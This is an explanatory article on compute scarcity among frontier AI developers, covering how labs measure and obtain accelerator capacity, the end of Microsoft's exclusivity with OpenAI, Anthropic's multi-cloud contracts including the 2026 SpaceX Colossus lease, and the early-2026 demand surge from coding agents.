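# Compute scarcity and the leasing of large GPU clusters between frontier AI developers

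## What compute is and how a lab obtains it

Compute is the computing capacity available to train, study and run AI models. Most of it consists of specialised chips, called accelerators, in large data centres. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX, called xAI until the two companies merged in February 2026). In 2019 a lab could meet its needs through a partnership with one cloud company. By 2026 the leading labs wanted more accelerators than their cloud providers could supply, and in May of that year Anthropic rented a whole data centre from SpaceX, which owns one of its competitors. The shortage also affects safety research and new releases, which need the same chips as a lab's other work.

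### Accelerators, training and inference

Running a neural network takes a very large number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once. The main accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still the industry's standard for comparison, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

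Training a frontier model takes far more than one such chip. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that training a frontier model can now occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months.

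These chips have to work as a single machine, called a cluster. In each step of training, every group of chips processes a different portion of the data and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The groups must then combine their results before the next step can begin. A slow chip or cable therefore holds up all the others, which is why so much of the money spent on a training cluster goes into the network. The cloud company CoreWeave installs links of up to 800 gigabits per second, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

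Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, is easier to spread across sites than training. A large model still needs several chips. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 holds 80. But once a group of chips holds a complete copy, it can answer requests without communicating with any other group, so a lab can place copies in different cities or with different cloud companies. CoreWeave uses smaller sites near customers for inference, where response time matters more, and larger sites for training.

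A third use is research compute, which a lab uses to run experiments, such as trying out ideas, training small models and testing large ones. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and a cofounder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that it is better to divide compute between research and development (R&D) and serving users than between training and inference. OpenAI's use of compute supports his view. The company split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

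A lab can move chips between training and inference only within limits. CoreWeave describes its infrastructure as "fungible" across the two, but this is a seller's description, and it fits large, recent Nvidia clusters best. A training cluster can serve users, though much of its expensive network then goes unused. Scheduling cannot turn a dozen small inference sites into one large training machine. Software written for Nvidia's chips also needs reworking before it runs well on TPUs or Trainium. Training runs around the clock, but inference requests peak while people are awake, so the capacity they free at night is available for only a few hours at a time. Epoch AI points out that where a cloud company sells access to a lab's model on its own platform, the lab may have no power to reassign those chips to research.

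### Three measures and one conversion

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) because a simple count of chips is misleading when a fleet contains more than one kind. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1, the data centre near Memphis that xAI built, held 200,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 from the faster Blackwell generation that followed. Together, these 230,000 GPUs make about 276,000 H100e.

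H100e measures only a cluster's rated speed. How much of that speed a lab gets depends on memory, network quality and the skill of its engineers. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful model computation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and it can differ widely between labs with the same H100e.

The third measure is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Companies often describe data centres this way, but some figures cover only the computing equipment, called IT power, while others cover the whole facility including cooling, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. The amount of computing per megawatt also depends on the chip. By Epoch AI's figures, it is about 754 H100e for Amazon's Trainium2 and about 945 for the Nvidia chips typical of late 2025.

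OpenAI has reported its computing capacity only in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips as follows.

Epoch AI estimates a 90% probability that OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure refers to IT power, partly because the industry usually means this and partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100 equivalents. After allowing for rounding and for error in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI's central estimate of IT power is 1,950 megawatts.

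An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, or 1,453 with a 14% allowance for other IT equipment. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws 2,090 watts by the same calculation but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s. At these rates, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.34 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if OpenAI had rented only H100s, or 2.36 million if it had rented only GB200s.

So the estimate depends on the mix of chips, which Epoch AI has to infer. It assumes that OpenAI rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for years. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resemble what Nvidia was selling between half a quarter and two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. This gives about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips, or the 945 H100e per megawatt mentioned above. Multiplied by 1,950 megawatts, that is 1.84 million H100e. The full model also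 includes the older A100, which does much less computing per watt, and repeats the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the rate of spending at the end of the year by the going price of a GPU-hour (the use of one GPU for one hour) implies 1.64 million H100e. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they use quite different evidence. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates were 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

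### Four ways to obtain compute

A lab has to estimate how much compute it will need, often years ahead. Heim told Scientific American that the right amount is impossible to forecast, and that a lab that builds too much pays heavily for idle chips. The ways of obtaining compute differ mainly in who bears the financial loss if the estimate is wrong.

The first option is to own the chips. Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI was the only independent lab that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. The owner pays for everything up front; xAI's Colossus site took about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024. How soon the chips can be used depends on what is already built at the site. CoreWeave needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. The wait is much longer if the site has no building or power connection yet.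 Technical faults can also cause delays. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months. If demand later falls, the owner is left with chips that lose value every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly avoided owning chips, though *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans data centres of its own.

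Most labs reserve capacity for several years from a cloud company, either a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies. Epoch AI counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The best known is CoreWeave, which began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. Contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer promises a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. Its customers pay 15–25% of the total in advance and the rest monthly, according to Lockwood.

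The cloud company borrows much of the remaining money. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owed $9.7 billion on loans secured by the equipment and its customers' promised payments. The lab's promise to pay thus lets the cloud company borrow to pay for the building, even though the lab owns none of it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the capacity it had under contract was on other companies' balance sheets, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

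Reserved capacity may arrive within weeks if the data centre is ready, but much of the capacity that cloud providers sell has not been built yet. CoreWeave had 3.1 GW of power under contract at the end of 2025 and just over 0.85 GW in operation. Delays are fairly common. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year in November 2025 because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre. The customer accepted later start and end dates, and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

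If demand falls during the term, the lab takes the loss because it must keep paying. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.) When the term ends, the cloud company bears the risk of not finding a new tenant. If the lab stops paying altogether, the cloud company and its lenders also lose money, and lenders to a young company with large losses may want more than its promise to pay. A financially stronger company can then offer a backstop, which is a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss. Epoch AI finds that institutional investors seem willing to lend against a lab's long-term commitments, at least when the suppliers who profit from the project take on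 some of the risk. Nvidia has given CoreWeave a related kind of protection. Under an agreement valued at $6.3 billion in September 2025, Nvidia must, through 2032, buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

A lab can also rent by the hour. It pays nothing in advance, gets the chips at once if any are free, and can stop at any time, so the cloud company bears the whole risk of weak demand. CoreWeave bills these customers monthly for what they use. Hourly rental works well for short experiments but poorly for a lab's main needs, because nobody guarantees that thousands of networked chips will be free on the same day. The cost is also large at that scale. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year. Hourly customers account for little of CoreWeave's revenue, 96% of which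 came from committed contracts in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*.

In a cluster lease, an arrangement that became prominent in 2026, one company uses most or all of a data centre's accelerators while another owns them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the terms of the best-known example, which SpaceX disclosed in its S-1. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion per month through May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and its larger neighbour Colossus 2. The fee was reduced in May and June while the capacity came into use. SpaceX had already paid for the chips and installed most of them, so Anthropic could expect delivery within weeks.

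According to the same passage of the S-1, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total if the lease runs its full term, but Anthropic is only committed to about three monthly payments, or $3.75 billion. If Anthropic's demand falls, SpaceX bears most of the loss and has to use the chips itself or find another tenant. Anthropic, in turn, can lose the capacity in three months, a risk that a five-year reservation is meant to remove.

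"Lease" is a loose term for these deals. SpaceX calls its contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", and CoreWeave, which also sells access to whole clusters, accounts for its contracts as services because it retains the right to choose which servers it uses. The Colossus deal stood out because the provider had its own frontier lab and had built the cluster to train its own models.

### What each lab can use

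Epoch AI's most recent estimates, from September 2026, cover the compute that each lab could use at the end of 2025, whoever owned it.

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI estimate of Anthropic's power |
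| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about Colossus |

The SpaceXAI figure comes from the documentation, but the announcement of the estimates gave 615,000. The five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

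The evidence behind these rows varies widely in quality. SpaceXAI's figure is the firmest because the company has stated how many chips it has. Anthropic's rests on a memo in which OpenAI, which had an interest in making its competitor look small, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity by power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025, a gap that late growth in the year or cheaper chips could explain. Two Amazon campuses, probably built for Anthropic, held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e, which offers some independent support for Anthropic's figure. The totals are also not strictly comparable. Anthropic's includes the chips on which cloud companies run its models for their own customers, while OpenAI's probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Epoch AI puts this difference at 10–25%.

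All these figures are now out of date, most visibly SpaceXAI's. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites, and about 1.1 million of that remained for its own lab after the lease to Anthropic. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which suggests that its capacity will more than triple within the year.

Meta and Google own far more compute than their labs can use. Meta had bought about 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2025, and roughly three-quarters were running. It also needs accelerators for the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, which support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about half of the working chips, plus a small amount of rented capacity. The half is a rough judgement, which Epoch calls "vibe-sy", because Meta does not publish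 how it divides its chips.

There is slightly more evidence about Google, which owned about 5 million H100e, with some 3.4 million in operation. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Part of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because it includes the chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also has to serve search, maps, translation and advertising. The average is 46%, or 1.58 million H100e. Both percentages involve a good deal of guesswork, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Much of the remaining cloud capacity goes to outside customers, including Anthropic.

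## 2019 to 2025: from one cloud provider to several

In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to run all its work on Microsoft's cloud. By the end of 2025 it had also signed with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Amazon, while Anthropic had contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Exclusivity suited OpenAI as long as money was harder to find than chips, but it became a problem when ChatGPT's growth required more computing capacity than Microsoft could, or would, build for a single customer.

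### Investment in exchange for exclusivity

OpenAI got its early computing at a deep discount. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 described an Amazon contract that gave the lab $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The contract was about to expire, and Microsoft wanted a well-known customer for Azure, its cloud business. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that Microsoft would donate $50 million of compute over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that played the video game Dota 2, but Microsoft's cloud executives decided they would lose too much money on it, and Google took the job.

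The 2019 agreement replaced discounts with investment. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build a computing platform for it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The court documents show that it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, an option to invest a second $1 billion, and an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought the cap was too high to matter much. She wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

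Accounts differ on how much of that first billion was cash. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had called it a cash investment. The Information's *Free Rent*, which drew on internal Microsoft data, found that the deal included so many Azure credits that OpenAI trained its models almost for free. There is less doubt about the $10 billion that Microsoft committed in January 2023. Albergotti's *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (2023) reported that a significant portion was in cloud purchases, which Microsoft released in stages.

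For a lab with only one permitted supplier, cash differs from credit less than it seems, because most of the cash goes back to the investor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls this "circular spending". Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), based on the companies' confidential documents, found it in all three partnerships it studied: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A dollar of credit costs the cloud company less than a dollar if the machines would otherwise stand idle, because the price includes its profit margin. During a shortage, the same credit costs the company whatever another customer would have paid.

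In return for its exclusivity, OpenAI got a supercomputer that an ordinary customer could not buy. Microsoft had built it for OpenAI's sole use by 2020 and ranked it among the five largest publicly known in the world. Some of the work of moving to Azure appears to have taken more than a year. The FTC staff noticed that a programmer had labelled a change to OpenAI's public code "move to azure" in December 2020, 17 months after the agreement, though one label on an old code library is thin evidence that the whole company was still moving.

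### Anthropic's two investors

Anthropic took investment from two cloud providers without giving either exclusivity. Google invested first, paying $300 million in early 2023 for a reported 10% stake and becoming Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*). In September of that year, Amazon promised up to $4 billion and became the "primary" provider for Anthropic's most important work. Anthropic said in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips "in addition to existing solutions", which left room for Google. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, and Anthropic named it the primary partner for training as well.

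Anthropic, too, agreed to buy cloud services from its investors. By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion, according to the FTC's count of public reports. In return, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's second investment. It had also committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested.

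*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded that the partnership did not give Google control of Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and its agreement to supply compute, which covered Nvidia chips as well as TPUs, was non-exclusive. The CMA was more worried about Microsoft, whose compute arrangements with OpenAI gave it "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI", according to the CMA finding quoted by the London law firm Macfarlanes. A lab with a single supplier therefore had a reason to look for others even before it ran short of chips.

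### Why a cloud company supplies its competitors

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each develop their own models and sell computing to a competing lab. Confidential documents in the FTC's report give the companies' reasons, but the FTC does not reveal which company wrote each document.

The cloud contract was an important motive for these partnerships. One company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for partnering. The same study quotes a cloud company's reasoning about the risk of its partner running out of money. The company expected at least to recover its spending on equipment, and if the lab defaulted, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. That reasoning holds while accelerators are scarce, but it would fail if the lab defaulted because overall demand for AI had collapsed, since no one else would want to rent the machines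 either.

Cloud providers also learned from their customers. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for planning data centres several years ahead. Labs tested their partners' new chips and suggested improvements, and at least one provider wanted to ensure that a leading lab did not train only on a competitor's hardware. Another planned to rely on its partner's models until its own were good enough. Microsoft went furthest towards independence from its partner. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to carry on alone.

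Microsoft's largest gain so far has come from its OpenAI shares. It had invested a little over $13 billion, and OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion in October 2025. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship (Quartz, 2026). That figure probably leaves out much of OpenAI's Azure bill. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025, and Microsoft was by far its largest supplier for most of that time.

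A cloud company has to weigh these gains against what it loses by having fewer chips for its own products. That loss was small in 2019 but grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The shortage of 2023 and the clouds' own limits

In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT was "so out of capacity" that users were having a bad experience. GeekWire reported, citing their text messages, that ChatGPT could serve 6 million people a day and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. OpenAI could not get enough chips even though Microsoft, its exclusive supplier, owned one of the largest clouds in the world.

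Smaller companies fared worse. By late 2023, AI developers reported waiting several months to rent accelerators from the major clouds, and one told reporters that it was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. In the FTC's documents, one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but could not sign long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers, on steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs and that this was encouraging hoarding. Long commitments thus gave a lab better access to GPUs as well as a lower price.

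Rents then fell from about $3 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. More chips had reached the market, as Nvidia's AI sales had more than quadrupled in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. That was enough to rent 209,000 H100-equivalents year-round (90% interval: 145,000 to 298,000), compared with 136,000 at $3 an hour.

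Lower rental prices did not end the shortage at the largest clouds. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity" and had been for several quarters. Amazon reported a similar shortage that October and said chips were the main constraint. Prices could fall during the shortage because a start-up that wants 64 H100s for a year can choose among dozens of sellers, whereas a frontier lab wants tens of thousands of the newest chips on one network, in a data center that may not have been built yet. By OpenAI's own power figures, its capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a supplier had to build very quickly to keep up.

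By late 2025 the bottleneck at Microsoft had moved from chips to buildings and electricity. Nadella said on the BG2 podcast that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Hood told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. She also said that it had to balance Azure's growth against the needs of its own researchers and applications, such as the Copilot assistants. An outside customer could therefore find Azure full while Microsoft was still installing new machines.

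Anthropic seems to have received most of Amazon's newest in-house chips, the Trainium2. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, which together draw about 1.2 GW. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 GW, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of the deployed chips.

### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included two kinds of exclusivity, which ended at different times. They restricted where OpenAI could obtain compute and where customers could use its models through an application programming interface (API), the paid connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

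OpenAI first turned to other providers through exceptions to its compute agreement with Microsoft. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, quoted a 2024 press report that OpenAI had arranged a data centre in Texas with one of Microsoft's competitors because it was growing impatient with Microsoft. An existing provision in the contract allowed this. The CMA also mentions waivers that Microsoft granted.

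In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Microsoft joined only as a technology partner and, as Data Center Dynamics noted, put in no equity. On the same day Microsoft (2025) replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new requirement before going to another supplier. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build more capacity "primarily for research and training of models". API requests still had to run on Azure, so OpenAI could use another provider's cluster to train models or run experiments, but not to relieve a shortage of chips for API customers.

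OpenAI quickly used its new freedom, signing a first contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and extending it in May and September. It also reached an agreement with Google Cloud around the middle of the year, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. Microsoft still held its right of first refusal throughout this period, so it either turned the business down or waived its claim. It may have lacked the data centers, and it may also have preferred not to borrow and build on that scale for one customer with large losses when other companies were willing to take the risk.

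Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. GeekWire found that a large investment led by SoftBank depended on this change, which required Microsoft's consent under the 2019 agreement. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft consented and gave up its right of first refusal. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 15 times what it had spent on all its cloud computing that year. Microsoft also gained the right to work without OpenAI on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

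Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services. That averages $5.4 billion a year, equal to a third of OpenAI's total cloud spending in 2025. Epoch AI instead dates the Amazon partnership to February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon were working on a further collaboration.

That collaboration tested the API rule. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2026) that "stateless" requests, which the system handles without any memory of earlier ones, would run on Azure even if they arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon. About two months later, in April 2026, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Azure still receives new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments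 to Microsoft will continue through 2030 up to a fixed total. GeekWire reported that Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models on its own platform.

Money and computing capacity together explain this sequence. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that using several providers gave the company "compute certainty". Microsoft kept a large stake in OpenAI and kept it as a very large customer, but no longer had to meet all of OpenAI's computing needs.

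### Anthropic's contracts in 2025

Anthropic had no exclusivity to undo, but it was much smaller. Its reported cloud spending rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, and by Epoch AI's estimates its compute grew almost sixfold between the ends of those years. (Its competitor xAI had decided in 2024 to build its own cluster instead of renting.)

Much of Anthropic's growth in compute came from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built around its Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025 and had more than 600 megawatts of IT power. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, so the campus had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, roughly two-fifths of the compute available to Anthropic.

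In October 2025 Anthropic agreed with Google to use up to one million TPUs, though neither company published a minimum. The companies put the value at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come into service in 2026. A million TPUv7s would have almost twice the rated speed of Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

In November Anthropic added Microsoft as a cloud provider. It committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, running on Nvidia chips, and may contract for up to a gigawatt more. In the same announcement, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, a return to the circular pattern in which suppliers invest in their customers. Microsoft became a supplier to and shareholder in OpenAI's closest competitor three weeks after it gave up its right of first refusal.

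The table lists the main contracts and sites of 2025. The Oracle figures come from press reports, the Rainier figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the companies announced the other amounts.

| Lab and provider | Date | Size | Length | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to about $22.4 billion over three contracts | First contract to October 2030 | Nvidia |
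| OpenAI, Google Cloud | Mid-2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, Oracle | September 2025 | About $300 billion, 4.5 GW | About five years from 2027 | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion in additional purchases | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 |
| Anthropic, Amazon (Project Rainier, Indiana) | End of 2025 | About 700,000 chips in place | Undisclosed | Trainium2 |
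| Anthropic, Google | October 2025 | Up to one million chips, over 1 GW in 2026 | Undisclosed | TPU |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion, with up to 1 GW more possible | Undisclosed | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin |

Adding the dollar amounts together would be misleading because some are ceilings and others are commitments, they run for different periods, and in several cases the provider still had to build the data centre. The Oracle contract alone is supposed to deliver more than twice the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

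### The engineering cost of several kinds of chip

OpenAI's new suppliers mostly offered the Nvidia chips it already used, so it could move its software between suppliers fairly easily. Anthropic, by contrast, had to run the same models on three families of chip.

Each family has its own software. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, do not run on other companies' chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. A lab can keep the mathematical description of its model, but it has to rewrite the code that controls how a particular chip moves data and performs each calculation. It has to repeat some of that work whenever the model or the chip changes. Scheduling also becomes harder, because a job prepared only for Trainium cannot use spare TPUs. A lab can therefore be short of one chip while another sits idle.

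Testing is a less obvious difficulty of running a model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is the best public account of it. The postmortem explains why some users of Anthropic's Claude models had been getting worse answers since August. Anthropic serves Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Three separate faults had lowered that quality, and two of them affected only TPUs.

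The harder of the two problems arose when the model chose the next word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one at random from the most likely. Claude is too large for a single chip, so this calculation is spread over many chips, and their results have to be consistent about which tokens are most likely. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers. To save time, the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had some of the steps done with 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit and 32-bit results could then rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether.

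Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip handles together). The error also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

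The other TPU fault came from a wrong setting. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get Thai characters in the answer.

The remaining fault affected the most people. Anthropic keeps separate groups of servers for ordinary requests and very long ones, and some ordinary requests to its Sonnet 4 model were going to the wrong group. At first this affected 0.8% of them, but a routine change in how the system spread its load raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A lab with only one kind of chip could make the same mistake, but using several platforms slowed the diagnosis because each fault produced different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic's regular tests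 had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. The company responded by running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

These costs are mainly engineers' time, and a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on compute can justify them if the additional chips are cheap or plentiful enough. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) observed in *TPUv7* that the two best models of November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3, ran mostly on TPUs and Trainium. But a lab that adapts its software to such chips becomes more dependent on the company that designs them. When the FTC published its report in January 2025, Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds. Google has since begun to sell TPUs outright, so a customer can keep its TPU software without renting from Google's cloud.

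## Early 2026: demand outruns capacity

Much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic ordered in 2025 had not been built when demand for their coding agents jumped in early 2026. The shortage affected Anthropic most. Its annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales times twelve) was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

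To complete a task such as fixing a bug, a coding agent calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, makes changes and runs tests, so one programmer can use as much compute as many people who only chat. Heim told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the compute. Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. By the spring, four million developers a week were using its coding agent, Codex.

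According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of 80 times a year, when the company had planned for 10. At that rate, revenue roughly triples in a quarter, which is close to what happened. At the planned rate, it would have grown from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March, so Anthropic had nearly twice the business it had planned for. If both rates had held for another quarter, it would have had almost three times as much as planned.

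### Outages, usage limits and the end of Sora

From mid-February, Claude had outages often enough that some business customers left. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. In the 90 days to April 8, Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99% availability that established cloud companies usually achieve, it would have been down for about 13 minutes.

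Software faults also cause outages, so the uptime figure alone does not prove that Anthropic was short of chips. Its new usage limits are clearer evidence. In late March, heavy users complained of reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic had told subscribers that their allowance would run down faster at peak times, which were 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. It temporarily doubled the allowance outside those hours. It also stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code had said Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

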